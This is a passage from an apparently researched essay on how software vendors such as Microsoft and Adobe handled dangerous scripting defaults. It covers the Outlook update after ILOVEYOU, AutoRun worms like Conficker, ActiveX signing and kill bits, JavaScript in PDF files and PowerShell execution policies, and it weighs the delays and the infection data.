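Microsoft put a test version of the update on the web, and the reaction was furious. The volunteer experts who advised other Outlook users called it the "HELL patch" and made badges with flames on them. According to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Patches Outlook for Better or Worse* and InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft's Security Moves*, it affected a wide range of products:

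| Product or task | Effect |
|---|---|
| Palm, Pocket PC and Windows CE handhelds | Needed approval at each synchronisation, and could no longer synchronise over a network |
| Sending a document round a list of reviewers from Word | Stopped working |
| Siebel's customer-management and SAP's business software | Lost free access to Outlook's data |
| Mail sent by Microsoft's SQL Server database | Restricted |
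| Antivirus scans | Likely to set off the address warning |

Outlook 2000 users who disliked the update could not uninstall it. They had to remove and reinstall Outlook or the whole of Office. Jan Loiselle, the head of a public relations firm, told Enterprise Systems Journal, "I'm not sure I want it fixed." Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Releases Love Bug Fix* (2000) suggested the fix might affect users more than the worms had.

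The test version gave administrators little or no control over the new restrictions. Lemson could not understand how anyone had expected to get away with that. Within about a week of the announcement, Microsoft promised to add controls, and it included them in the version released in June. An administrator could fill in a form on the company's mail server to choose which attachments to block and when the warnings would appear. One developer recalls in the comments on Sinofsky's memoir, Hardcore Software, that he had to turn on only one or two options to get his company's application working again. Home users and small firms without a Microsoft mail server could not change these settings. Mosher recommended that even larger companies put off the update until they had worked out how it would affect their software.

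### Did customers want scripting?

Before the update came out, Microsoft defended the features behind the worms. In *Microsoft's Outlook* (Berinato, Fisher and Holland, 2000), Lisa Gurry, a product manager for Office, said that customers had asked for scripting because it made the products more flexible. She added that every operating system could run scripts and that people could write viruses for any of them.

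Bishop partly supports her second point. He argued that someone could write an equally damaging worm for the Macintosh or Unix, since both had scripting languages. But critics complained that Windows did little to stop worms. The security site Attrition, which reposted the article with comments, replied that Microsoft made scripts "exceptionally easy" to run and gave little thought to whether they were harmful. *Outlook vulnerability feeds MS flames* (Webster, 2000) excerpts an article in which Carey Nachenberg of the antivirus company Symantec blamed uniformity, saying that computers become extremely vulnerable when over 90% of them run the same software. Richard M. Smith, an independent security consultant, welcomed the update but told InternetNews it was the first time in two years he had heard Microsoft admit it had to do something.

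The backlash suggests that Gurry was right about demand. Businesses depended on programs that controlled Outlook, and they were angry when those programs broke. But this demand doesn't justify the default. The programming interface was switched on for everyone, including people who used Outlook only to write to relatives and didn't need it, and a script from a stranger could use it as freely as a company's own sales software could.

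Sinofsky changed his emphasis over the years. In June 2000 he called customer education "very important" and pointed out that ILOVEYOU would not have spread if people had not opened the attachment. Twenty years later, The Register's *Ex-Microsoft Office chief reflects on early malware* reported his view that warnings are useless to people in the middle of a task, because they want to get on with it and "no one reads text when there is an OK button right there."

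Yet two of the four parts of his own update were dialog boxes. They had some advantages over the attachment warning. A user who double-clicks a love letter wants to read it and sees the warning as an obstacle. The address and sending prompts could appear when the user had asked for nothing, which was a sign of trouble, and a careless click on the default answer refused the request. A worm also needed approval for each message it sent. But people who synchronised a handheld every day would get used to clicking "Yes".

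The update also had gaps. Outlook 2000 came with a second programming interface that could send mail, and Microsoft advised users to remove it by hand because the update could not. In 2001, two Air Force Academy faculty members found other weaknesses that a skilled programmer could still exploit, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Air Force Paper Details Vulnerabilities in Patched Outlook* (2001).

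More seriously, a worm didn't need Outlook to send mail. Lemson's colleagues held a contest to write programs that would send mail without it. Hers connected directly to a mail server, took about ten minutes to write and was 11 lines long. The winning program opened an account with a web email service and sent its message from there. Lemson says the team always expected virus writers to get around the blocks, and mainly wanted to stop them from using Outlook's legitimate features to do harm. By 2004, when she was writing, a worm could find addresses in saved web pages and send its own mail. Blocking the attachment was the more lasting protection because it kept the worm from running.

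### Fourteen months or 35 days

Microsoft released the update 35 days after ILOVEYOU, which shows how fast it could move once it had decided to break existing features. Anne McKeon, a product manager at Microsoft Canada, told IT World Canada there was "no question" that ILOVEYOU had spurred the release. How long users went without protection is better measured from Melissa, a little over 14 months before the update, because Melissa had already shown what a virus could do with Outlook.

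The full delay was longer than either figure, because the update was at first an optional download. There was no version for Outlook 97, and people with Outlook 2000 first had to install a large service release. Microsoft said nearly a million customers downloaded the service release in its first eight weeks, a small number for a program that was on most office PCs. Outlook 2002, released the following year, had the protections built in, so many people probably got them only when they bought a new version. Microsoft published no figures showing when most users had them.

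### VBScript since 2000

The update blocked script files in Outlook but left Windows Script Host on, so a VBScript file that reached the computer by another route still ran when the user double-clicked it. In May 2000, CERT/CC had advised people to consider turning Windows Script Host off, but cautioned that they might lose functions they wanted.

In October 2023, Microsoft announced that it would retire VBScript (BetaNews, *Microsoft is deprecating VBScript in Windows*, 2023). Microsoft's stated reason is that more capable languages, such as JavaScript and PowerShell, are now available, and it does not mention worms. It is removing VBScript in three phases. In the first, which began with the 2024 version of Windows 11, VBScript became an optional component that is installed and on by default. In the second, which Microsoft (2025) expected in about 2026 or 2027, it will be off by default.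 The third phase, complete removal, has no date. Ebi Study's *VBScript廃止はいつ* (2026), a Japanese guide for administrators, found in October 2026 that VBScript was still on by default and that the switch to off by default was due around 2027.

One obstacle to removing VBScript is that Microsoft's own software still uses it. Businesses activate Windows with a script called slmgr.vbs, which will stop working when Microsoft removes the language. TechSpot's *Microsoft warns that killing VBScript could break Windows activation for businesses* (2026) reports that a PowerShell replacement reached Windows 11 only in August 2026, and that Windows Server will not get it until its next major release. In *Windows Insiders* (2026), a post on Microsoft's forum, Karl-WE lists printer management and remote administration among the other tasks that depend on VBScript. He also found that AMD's chipset drivers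 use it to identify the computer they are on, and fail if it is missing.

If Microsoft keeps to 2027, Windows will have run VBScript files by default for about 27 years after ILOVEYOU.

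## AutoRun on USB drives

ILOVEYOU spread only when people double-clicked an attachment. Some worms on USB drives required even less action from users because of AutoRun, which Microsoft had introduced in Windows 95 to make software on CDs easier to install.

When someone inserted a disc, Windows looked in the disc's main folder for a text file called autorun.inf. The file named a program on the disc, and Windows started it. Randy Abrams, a former Microsoft security technician, told Dark Reading that the company built AutoRun for people who didn't know how to install software, and later extended it to USB drives and other external media.

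CDs were fairly safe because no computer could write to one after it left the factory, so a worm could not copy itself onto the disc. Buyers had to trust only the publisher, but that trust was sometimes misplaced. In 2005, Sony's music CDs silently installed anti-copying software on customers' computers (The Register, *Microsoft aims 'non-security' update at gaping security hole*, 2009).

Any computer can write to USB drives, and people carry them between home, work and college. Schouwenberg (2009), in *To run or not to run?*, compared the spread of malware on USB drives to the spread of viruses on floppy disks some 15 years earlier. He warned that even a new MP3 player or satnav could arrive infected.

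Brown's *Memory stick worms* (2007) describes how the worms worked. An infected stick held an autorun.inf file and a program. Once Windows ran the program, it copied both files to every disk and shared drive it could reach, then opened the stick's folder as usual so the user noticed nothing. The program stayed in memory and infected each drive the user plugged in later. Some worms hid in a fake recycle bin on the stick, where they survived even if the user emptied the bin.

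How much the user had to do depended on the version of Windows. Schouwenberg lists the differences, which came partly with service packs, Microsoft's large bundles of updates:

| Version | What started the program on a USB drive |
|---|---|
| XP, up to Service Pack 1 | Plugging in the drive |
| XP, Service Packs 2 and 3 | Opening the drive in Windows Explorer, the file manager |
| Vista | Accepting the default choice in a menu |

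The menu was part of AutoPlay, a related feature that lets the user choose what to do with a new disc or drive. Schouwenberg thought it was easy to guess which option most people would pick.

### Conficker and the AutoPlay menu

The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread rapidly in January 2009, partly because a new variant could travel on USB drives, according to TahawulTech. It could also infect computers through a Windows bug, by guessing passwords, and by using AutoRun on shared network drives. Microsoft had patched the bug in October 2008, but the patch did not protect against infected USB drives, because AutoRun was working as intended.

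Conficker exploited the AutoPlay menu in Windows Vista by disguising its own entry. The autorun.inf file could set the wording of its menu entry, and Conficker's read "Open folder to view files". Windows had an entry with nearly the same words, so the user saw two options that seemed to do the same thing, with the worm's listed first. Cohen admitted in *Improvements to AutoPlay*, a post for Microsoft's Windows 7 blog, that even a knowledgeable person who avoided untrusted software could easily pick the wrong one.

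By February 2009, The Register put the number of machines infected with Conficker at more than 10 million. Plenty of other malware also used AutoRun. Cohen cites a study of business computers in which malware that could spread this way made up 17.7% of infections in the second half of 2008, more than any other category.

### Turning it off

AutoRun was hard to turn off. Brown complained that the setting for disabling it applied to only one user at a time, which was awkward for a company, and that it had several known bugs. Windows also stored information about every drive that had been connected before, and this information overrode the setting. Brown and a colleague, Emin Atac, worked out a three-line change to the Windows registry that made Windows treat every autorun.inf file as empty.

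In January 2009 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, recommended their method. US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* called Microsoft's instructions "not fully effective". Even with AutoRun disabled for all drives, Windows might still run a program when the user clicked a drive's icon. Microsoft had released a fix in May 2008, but XP users had to find and install it themselves. Microsoft began sending it out automatically on 24 February 2009. The fix let users fully disable AutoRun but left it on by default.

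On 28 April, Microsoft announced in *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) and several other posts that AutoPlay in Windows 7 would by default ignore the program named in autorun.inf unless it was on a CD or DVD. Cohen explained that Windows could not tell whether the hardware maker, a person or malware had added the autorun.inf entry. Schouwenberg had suggested allowing digitally signed programs, but Microsoft made no such exception. The new default did not apply to USB drives that identify themselves as CD drives, which some manufacturers sold so that their software could start automatically.

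Christopher (2009) explained in *Changes in Windows to Meet Changes in Threat Landscape* that the change spared CDs because malware generally can't spread on discs it can't write to. But many people burned their own discs, and a reader commenting on Cohen's post named three families of malware that added themselves to the folder where Windows collects files for burning. Other readers objected to the change itself. One supplied a product to clients who wanted it to install itself as soon as they plugged in a USB stick.

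People with XP or Vista had to wait for an update, which almost certainly came out on 25 August 2009. Microsoft's security advisory on AutoRun (2009) gives that date and has a matching entry in its revision log. Hasse's *AutoPlay Windows 7 behavior backported* also gives that date, but two Microsoft publications from 2011 give November. At first the update was available only from Microsoft's download site, so people had to look for it.

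Microsoft added its anti-AutoRun update to Windows Update on 8 February 2011. The company described the update as "important", a category that normally installs automatically. But Sean (2011) reported in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post for the security company F-Secure, that it was listed as optional on his XP machine. Microsoft called this a miscommunication. Two weeks later it made the update automatic without announcing the change, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft pushes anti-AutoRun update at XP, Vista users* (2011).

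### What happened to infections

The update amounted to a natural experiment, because Microsoft changed one feature on a huge number of computers in a short time and was already counting infections on them. Its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which ran on more than 600 million computers a month, removed common malware and reported what it found.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, the tool was finding 59% fewer infections from malware that spreads through AutoRun per scanned XP computer than in 2010, and 74% fewer per scanned Vista computer. XP and Vista computers had 1.3 million fewer of these infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*.

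Other percentages appeared in the press at the same time, because Microsoft had published several comparisons:

| Reported fall | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 59% on XP, 74% on Vista | Infections per scanned computer | 2010 |
| 62% on XP SP3, 68% on Vista SP1, 82% on Vista SP2 | Infection rate for each service pack (SP) | January 2011 |
| 68% on all versions of Windows | Number of infections | May 2010 |
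| About 80% | Detections by Microsoft's antivirus software for businesses | February 2011 |

The second row comes from Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) and the third from Engadget's *Microsoft to malware* (2011). The two figures of 68% match by coincidence. The last row comes from Microsoft's *Windowsの自動実行機能 (Autorun) の無効化の効果について考える* (2011), a Japanese post that also pairs the 62% for XP with the 74% for Vista, although the two figures have different starting points.

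Windows 7 had the new behaviour from the start, so comparing it with older versions helps show whether the update caused the fall in infections. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for Rimecud, a worm that made heavy use of AutoRun. Infections per 1,000 scans fell by 2.7 on XP SP3 and 2.2 on Vista SP2, but by only 0.1 on Windows 7. If Rimecud had been declining for some other reason, infections should have fallen noticeably on Windows 7 as well.

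However, Windows 7 already had few infections. *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (Stewart, 2011) reports that in an average month of 2010, before the update, antivirus software detected one of the AutoRun worms for 13% of XP users and 9% of Windows 7 users, yet XP users were nearly 10 times as likely to end up infected. If that ratio held for Rimecud, a fall on Windows 7 proportional to the one on XP would have been only about 0.3 per 1,000. The actual fall was even smaller, but the contrast between the two systems is weaker than it appears from the raw numbers.

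XP Service Pack 2 should be a better comparison because it had the old AutoRun but didn't get the update, as Microsoft no longer supported it. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reports that infections on Service Pack 2 changed little, which would be good evidence that the update worked. But a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Windows Much Safer After Microsoft Killed Autorun* saw a large drop for Service Pack 2 over the same period, and pointed out that the update would then deserve less credit.

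Even a large drop would be ambiguous, because fewer infected computers mean fewer infected USB sticks for everyone. Stewart called this a "secondhand smoke" effect. Computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus software also reported fewer attempted infections after the update. Both comparison groups may therefore have benefited from an update they didn't receive, which would make it look less effective than it was.

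Some of Microsoft's other counts fell much less. Faulhaber and colleagues report that detections of Autorun, a catch-all name for worms of this type, fell by only about 1% between the first and second quarters of 2011, while detections of Rimecud fell by 14%. The counts include attempts that antivirus software blocked, and the first quarter includes several weeks after the update. Even so, the counts suggest that many infected USB sticks were still in use.

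The data also can't show how any particular computer became infected. Most of these worms could spread by several methods, and the removal tool recorded only that it had found a worm. Faulhaber and colleagues therefore divided infections equally among the methods each worm could use, so 100 cases of Conficker became 25 for each of its four methods. On this basis they attributed 26% of infections in the first half of 2011 to AutoRun on removable drives and 17% to AutoRun on network drives. The equal split is an assumption, and the true shares could be quite different. The tool also reached mainly computers that received regular updates, so the results provide little information about other computers.

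Some attackers had already begun to use shortcut files. Stuxnet, a worm apparently built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, exploited a bug that made Windows run a program as soon as it displayed a shortcut's icon. Microsoft patched the bug in August 2010, but attackers added the method to several older worms that had relied on AutoRun, and detections rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011. *autorun.inf and .lnk Malware* (de Beaupre, 2010) describes another worm that didn't need the bug. It hid the folders on a drive and left shortcuts with the same names for the user to double-click. These substitutes don't seem to have immediately made up for the loss of AutoRun, since total infection rates on XP SP3 and Vista also fell after the update.

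### "It's not a bug, it's a feature"

Microsoft released the update to stop worms but called it "non-security". Adam Shostack, a program manager at the company, gave two reasons on the day it reached Windows Update. The first was that Microsoft used "vulnerability" to mean accidental functionality that lets someone violate a system's security. AutoRun was deliberate, and Microsoft had documented it, so "it's not a bug, it's a feature". The second was that a security update should fix a problem in all its known forms, and this one left AutoRun working on CDs.

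Microsoft's handling of the switch that failed to turn AutoRun off is consistent with this reasoning, which has since reappeared in arguments about AI agents. The fault was an accident, and it received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On Vista, Microsoft delivered the fix as part of a security bulletin. The company thus treated the faulty switch as a possible security flaw, but regarded leaving AutoRun on as a design decision.

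This classification made it easier for Microsoft to release the update slowly. Security updates normally go out automatically, whereas the AutoRun update spent over 17 months on the download site. Shostack acknowledged that some organisations widely deploy only the updates that come through Windows Update. Those organisations probably went without this one. Microsoft could still have sent it out automatically, as it had done in 2009 with the fix for AutoRun's off switch, which was also a "non-security" update on XP.

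Microsoft's partners were a bigger obstacle. Shostack wrote that the company hadn't wanted to shut off a useful feature "without a conversation", and that partners had raised concerns. When The Register asked what had taken so long, Jerry Bryant of Microsoft's security response team said the industry had needed time to move to newer technology built into Windows.

Critics disagreed. Abrams's *Autorun and Windows 7* (May 2010) called AutoRun "Microsoft's longest unpatched vulnerability" and said that every security expert knew the update should be critical, not optional. Infections by AutoRun malware peaked the following month at about 1.8 million, ten months after Microsoft had a working update. Shostack's definition is a reasonable way to sort updates, but it depends on what the programmers intended and ignores how many people are getting infected. Judged by the number of infections, Abrams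 was right that the update was urgent.

The full delay is hard to measure because it is unclear when the abuse began. Brown was already seeing many USB worms in October 2007, so the delay was at least three years and four months. If malware had abused AutoRun for more than a decade, as The Register stated, the delay was over ten years. Nearly 22 months of the delay fell between Microsoft announcing the safer default for Windows 7 and delivering it automatically to existing XP and Vista users.

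## ActiveX controls and JavaScript in PDF files

In 1996, Microsoft added ActiveX to Internet Explorer, which let a web page install and run a program on a visitor's computer. Microsoft trusted digital signatures much more then than it did in 2009, when it restricted AutoRun and made no exception for signed programs.

An ActiveX control was a program that usually did something for a web page that the browser could not do by itself, such as playing audio. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* describes how controls were loaded. The page specified the control and the address where the browser could find it. If the computer did not already have the control, Internet Explorer downloaded it, checked its signature if the settings required this, loaded it into the browser's memory and ran it. Office documents could also load controls.

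ActiveX controls were normally native code, which the processor executes directly, and they ran with the user's full permissions. Java, a rival way to put programs in web pages, ran them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. In August 2000, twenty invited experts met in Pittsburgh to discuss the risks of ActiveX. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), controls had no sandbox, and nobody could impose one from outside. The experts saw this as a benefit as well as a risk, because controls could do useful things that sandboxed programs could not.

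### What a signature proves

The original safeguard was Authenticode, a signature system that Microsoft launched in August 1996 with VeriSign, a company that issues digital certificates. Developers proved their identity to VeriSign, received a certificate and used it to sign their controls. By default, Internet Explorer 3.0 refused to download unsigned controls. Microsoft (1996) quoted a manager at the company behind RealAudio, an early audio player, who was pleased that users could now "feel confident about where the software came from".

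Fred McLain, a Seattle-area programmer, considered ActiveX fundamentally unsafe. On 17 June 1996 he posted a control called Exploder, which waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and then turned the computer off if the hardware allowed it. By 23 August he had signed the control with a certificate from VeriSign. Authenticode worked as Microsoft had designed it, identifying McLain as the publisher and confirming that the control was intact, but this did not prevent the control from turning off the computer.

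McLain said he had been restrained, since he could just as easily have reformatted the disk. Microsoft replied in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), which concedes that "Authenticode doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent." Microsoft argued that signatures made publishers accountable because victims would know whom to complain to or sue. Publishers would therefore, it argued, take as much care as they did with software sold in shops.

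This assumes that victims can trace the damage to the control that caused it. O'Reilly points out that a hostile control could delete itself and any record of its signature, or wait three months before doing anything noticeable. Internet Explorer kept no detailed log of the controls it had run. Even a victim who identified the publisher might find it was abroad or had no money.

After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate because he had broken the pledge that software publishers made when they received one. It had never before revoked a certificate without the holder's permission. But Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate had been revoked, so Exploder kept working until users upgraded to version 3.0.1, and even then the check depended on their settings. Supporters of ActiveX cited the incident as evidence that the system had contained the damage.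 But the case was unusually easy because McLain had signed the control with his own name and told everyone what it did.

Even the name on a certificate could be wrong. In January 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Microsoft warned its customers about them that March.

### Honest controls in the wrong hands

Few people followed McLain's example. The experts in Pittsburgh knew of very few deliberately malicious controls and were much more worried about attackers misusing legitimate ones. Any web page could send commands to an installed control if the control's developer had marked it "safe for scripting", and nobody checked the developer's judgement.

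O'Reilly gives the example of a control that a computer maker signs and distributes to delete temporary files left over from installing software. The web page supplies the name of the file to delete, so an attacker can build a page that names an important Windows file instead. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare had the same weakness, because it used its own authority on a file an outsider had chosen.

In August 1999 Microsoft admitted that two of its own controls were wrongly marked as safe. One could create and change files on the user's disk. The other could read the computer's settings and had a memory bug. Microsoft (1999) said that together they let a web page do "anything on the computer that the user could do." CERT Coordination Center's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* warned that viruses could also use the first control from a formatted email. Microsoft largely blocked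 this in 2000 by moving Outlook messages to the Restricted sites zone.

Signatures could even help the attacker. A control remains signed after someone discovers a flaw in it. According to the Pittsburgh report, an attacker can keep a copy of the flawed version and offer it from his own website. The victim sees the name of a company she trusts and agrees to install it.

### From blocking single controls to blocking most of them

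Microsoft dealt with one of the two controls in 1999 by setting its "kill bit", a Windows registry entry meant to stop Internet Explorer from loading it. This is stricter than removing the "safe for scripting" mark. Microsoft's *How to stop an ActiveX control from running in Internet Explorer* explains that the browser still prompts the user about whether to run a control without the mark, but normally doesn't load one whose kill bit is set. Microsoft could also set kill bits for other companies' controls, as it did in 2008 for one in Yahoo's Music Jukebox.

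A kill bit is useful only after someone has found the flaw, and it has no effect in programs that ignore it, as Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008) acknowledges. It can also disable other features. Microsoft's *MS08-050* (2008) describes a control that could leak email addresses. Testing showed that a kill bit, which had seemed the right fix, partly disabled Remote Assistance, the Windows tool for helping someone over the internet. Fixing a flaw took much more work when it was in Microsoft's programming tools, because any company that had used them to build a control might have copied the flaw into it. InternetNews' *Black Hat* quotes a researcher who thought this could explain why a fix took 18 months to coordinate.

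Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, changed how users installed new controls. Until then, a page that wanted to install a signed control could make Internet Explorer show a dialog box that the user had to answer before doing anything else in the browser. Jeff Davis, who worked on the browser, described in Microsoft's *XP SP2 RC1* how websites exploited this. When a user clicked No, a message told her to install the control and the same dialog came back. She could not close or leave the page. Davis wrote that "most people eventually click yes just to get on with their lives".

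Service Pack 2 replaced the dialog with the Information Bar, a strip above the page showing that the browser had blocked a control. Users could ignore it and keep browsing, but to install the control they had to click the bar, choose the installation from a menu and approve the publisher. In *Part 5*, Microsoft's guide to the changes, Andersen and Abella (2004) expected fewer people to install software by accident. Users could also tell Windows never to run anything from a particular publisher. One reader of Davis's post was "horrified" that this had not been possible from the start.

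The Information Bar had little effect on attacks through controls that were already on the computer. For a time, the file-compression program WinZip installed one that was unsafe for web pages to use, and people with Internet Explorer 6 could have their computers infected just by visiting a malicious site. Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, disabled most installed controls until the user allowed them. Its developers had decided that running a control should be "the exception, not the rule", according to Microsoft's *IE7 Security in Brief*. About 60 controls that their makers had clearly designed for the web, including the Flash player for animations and video, still ran without a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer*.

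An attack in July 2009 shows how much difference this made. Attackers had found a memory bug in a Microsoft video control that was not meant for web pages but was marked as safe for them. Eric Lawrence, whose later article on AI injection attacks appeared on text/plain, compared the versions of the browser in Microsoft's *Internet Explorer's ActiveX Security Mitigations in Use*:

| Version | Protection against the attack before Microsoft issued a kill bit |
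|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 6 | None |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Control disabled by default; on Windows Vista, Protected Mode also made it harder to install malware |
| Internet Explorer 8 | As in version 7, plus memory protection on recent versions of Windows, which made the bug harder to exploit |

Lawrence explained how the protections worked but did not count victims. Still, Internet Explorer 7 had disabled the control almost three years earlier, and no one at Microsoft had needed to know about the bug to do so.

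Customers often asked Lawrence why Microsoft didn't drop ActiveX. He replied that they could turn it off in seconds, but that many websites would then work badly or not at all. In 2008 Will Dormann, an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, wanted Internet Explorer 8 to disable it by default. OSnews' *ActiveX in IE 8* predicted this would be difficult because so many companies had internal websites that needed it.

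Office took much longer to follow. By default, it asked users before enabling ActiveX controls in a document, and like other such prompts, this one could be approved just to get to the document. The new default, announced in University of Toronto's *ActiveX will be disabled by default in Microsoft Office Apps* (2024), is to "Disable all controls without notification". It arrived with Office 2024 in October of that year, about 18 years after Internet Explorer 7, and began to reach Microsoft 365 subscribers in April 2025. It covers Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio. Users and administrators can turn controls back on, but documents no longer prompt them to. TechRadar's *ActiveX is now being blocked by default in Microsoft 365* (2025) reports that Microsoft made the change because of how much access the controls have to the user's system, which had been the main complaint about them since 1996.

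### Scripts inside PDF files

PDF files can contain scripts, though many people assumed they were as harmless as the printed pages they resemble. Adobe's free Reader program and the paid version, Acrobat, can run JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages. A script in a PDF can respond to events, such as the user opening the file or filling in a box. It can add up the total on an order form or reject a date that doesn't exist. Adobe's *JavaScript Controls*, a guide for administrators, calls JavaScript one of the programs' "most powerful features".

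Microsoft had given ActiveX controls and Office macros the user's full permissions, but Adobe gave these scripts fewer, so an attacker also needed a bug. The scripts could call many functions built into Reader, and some of these contained programming errors that let a script take control of the program and do whatever the user could. Cisco Talos' *Acrobat JavaScript Blacklist Framework* lists six functions that attackers had heavily exploited for months. Scripts also helped attackers avoid detection by storing the malicious code in disguised form and decoding it only when the file was open.

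Adobe could patch each bug, but attackers often had several weeks to exploit it first. On 19 February 2009, the company warned of a flaw that criminals were already using against selected targets, and expected to have a patch by 11 March. In the meantime, people could turn off JavaScript. Qualys' *Should JavaScript be Disabled in Adobe Acrobat by Default?* (2009) raised the question of whether that should be the default setting.

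In December 2009, attackers exploited a flaw in Reader and Acrobat that Adobe had not yet patched, the fourth such attack that year by SC Media's count. A function for playing media kept using a piece of memory after Reader had released it, so an attacker who controlled the contents of that memory could run his own code. Reader's installer also set Internet Explorer to open PDFs automatically, so a web page could supply the file without the victim choosing to open it, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Adobe Acrobat and Reader contain a use-after-free vulnerability* (2009).

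### Advice, a blocklist and a sandbox

Adobe (2009) promised a patch by 12 January 2010, four weeks after its warning, and offered two ways to stay safe until then. One was to turn off JavaScript in Reader's preferences. This stopped the attack, but whenever the user opened a PDF that contained a script, including an attacker's, Reader displayed a prompt to turn JavaScript back on.

Adobe Reader's JavaScript Blacklist Framework worked much like the ActiveX kill bit. An administrator listed a function in the Windows registry, and when a PDF tried to call it, Reader refused to run it and warned the user. Forms that didn't need that function still worked. But the administrator had to know which function to block, and Talos found no official list. Stevens (2010), in *Adobe Reader JavaScript Blacklist Framework*, tried several ways to block "unescape", a decoding function that malicious PDFs often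 used. None worked, because the framework covered only the functions Adobe had added, not those built into JavaScript.

In July 2010 Adobe announced Protected Mode, which it released that November in Reader X. On by default, it ran the parts of the program that process PDF files in a sandbox with fewer permissions than the user had. According to Threatpost's *Assessing the Adobe Reader X Sandbox*, code in the sandbox could not freely install software, start other programs or change system files. Microsoft helped Adobe build Protected Mode, drawing on its own work on Protected View in Office 2010.

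Brad Arkin, Adobe's director of product security, told Krebs on Security (2010) that the sandbox was meant to limit what an attacker could do after finding a flaw. An Adobe spokesperson said in eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives* that an attacker would now need a second flaw to escape the sandbox and install malware. Adobe's announcement, reposted by djtechnocrat (2010) in *Adobe Reader X Now Available*, called sandboxing "not a security silver bullet".

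The first version of the sandbox restricted only what Reader could write, according to eWeek's *Adobe Reader to Get Sandboxing Security Technology*. This made it hard for an attacker to install malware or delete files, but offered much less protection against reading the user's files.

JavaScript stayed on by default in Adobe Reader X. Commenters on Krebs on Security (2010) noticed this when the version came out, and one complained that upgrading had also reset the preferences of people who had turned JavaScript off. Adobe's current help page, *JavaScripts in PDFs as a security risk*, still tells users to uncheck a box if they want to disable it. Purple Notes' *Disable JavaScript Adobe Reader DC*, a guide to checking the setting on Windows, also treats JavaScript as enabled unless an administrator has set a policy against it.

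### Removing a capability or confining it

Microsoft eventually stopped most web pages and Office documents from using ActiveX, while Adobe kept JavaScript and limited the damage it could do. The two strategies overlap, since Internet Explorer 7 also had a sandbox on Windows Vista and Office users can still enable controls they need. No study compares the number of victims under each strategy. An attack on Reader that became known in 2026 shows that confinement can still leave some things exposed.

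On 26 March 2026, somebody submitted a suspicious PDF to EXPMON, a service that analyses files for exploits. Haifei Li, one of EXPMON's creators, found that the file used a previously unknown flaw in Acrobat Reader, and published the discovery on 7 April. Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months (CVE-2026-34621)* reports that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since November 2025, and possibly earlier. Some of the documents were in Russian and concerned the oil and gas industry, which suggests that the attackers chose their targets.

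The attack began with a script that ran when the victim opened the file. Reader reserves some JavaScript functions for trusted scripts, but the flaw let the attacker's script gain access to these functions by altering objects inside the program. According to Sophos' *Adobe Reader zero-day vulnerability in active exploitation*, the script could use them to steal information about the user and the computer, and possibly to prepare further attacks. Adobe released an emergency fix that April.

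A sandbox is a weak defence against this kind of theft if the confined program can still read valuable data and send it out. It is unclear whether the attackers could also escape the sandbox and install malware. If they could not, Protected Mode may have prevented something worse. Turning off JavaScript would have stopped the script from running even before Li discovered the flaw, much as Internet Explorer 7 had disabled the vulnerable video control in advance.

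However, removal works only for features that a vendor is willing to remove. Microsoft let Flash run by default in Internet Explorer 7 because so many websites used it. PDF files could also contain Flash content, and in the week that Reader X came out, Adobe had to patch a flaw in Reader's Flash component that attackers were already exploiting. A sandbox can provide some protection when people refuse to give up a feature.

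The delay for ActiveX in web pages was about seven years from the 1999 warning about viruses to Internet Explorer 7, or ten years if counted from Exploder. It was longer for people who kept Internet Explorer 6, who were still exposed in 2009. For JavaScript in Reader, the delay since the attacks of February 2009 had reached almost 18 years by December 2026, and Adobe has set no date for turning JavaScript off by default.

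## PowerShell, AppleScript and Power Automate

Microsoft restricted ActiveX only after years of abuse, but it gave PowerShell strict defaults from its first release in 2006. PowerShell is a scripting language and a window for typing commands, which administrators use for jobs such as changing a setting on hundreds of computers at once. According to Microsoft's *Heading Off Malicious Code*, it was the first language the company designed after it began the Trustworthy Computing campaign in 2002 to put security ahead of new features.

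### Scripts that open in Notepad

ILOVEYOU spread because Windows ran a VBScript file when someone double-clicked it. Double-clicking a PowerShell script opens it in Notepad instead of running it. To run it, the user has to start PowerShell and type the file's location as well as its name, even if she is already in the right folder.

By default PowerShell will still refuse, because of a setting called the execution policy:

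| Policy | What PowerShell will run |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Single commands, but no script files |
| AllSigned | Only scripts signed by a trusted publisher |
| RemoteSigned | Any script written on the computer; downloaded scripts only if signed or unblocked |
| Unrestricted | Any script, with a warning for downloaded ones |
| Bypass | Any script, with no warning |

Restricted was the original default. It still applies on ordinary Windows computers where nobody has chosen a policy, according to Microsoft's documentation.

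In 2006 antivirus companies reported a "PowerShell Worm" that spread through the file-sharing network Kazaa. Microsoft's *Windows PowerShell and the “PowerShell Worm”* (2006) lists the steps a victim had to take to catch it: download the file, change its extension, start PowerShell by hand, loosen the execution policy as an administrator and type the script's full location. According to the post, the RemoteSigned policy would still have let the worm run, because Kazaa did not label its downloads as coming from the internet.

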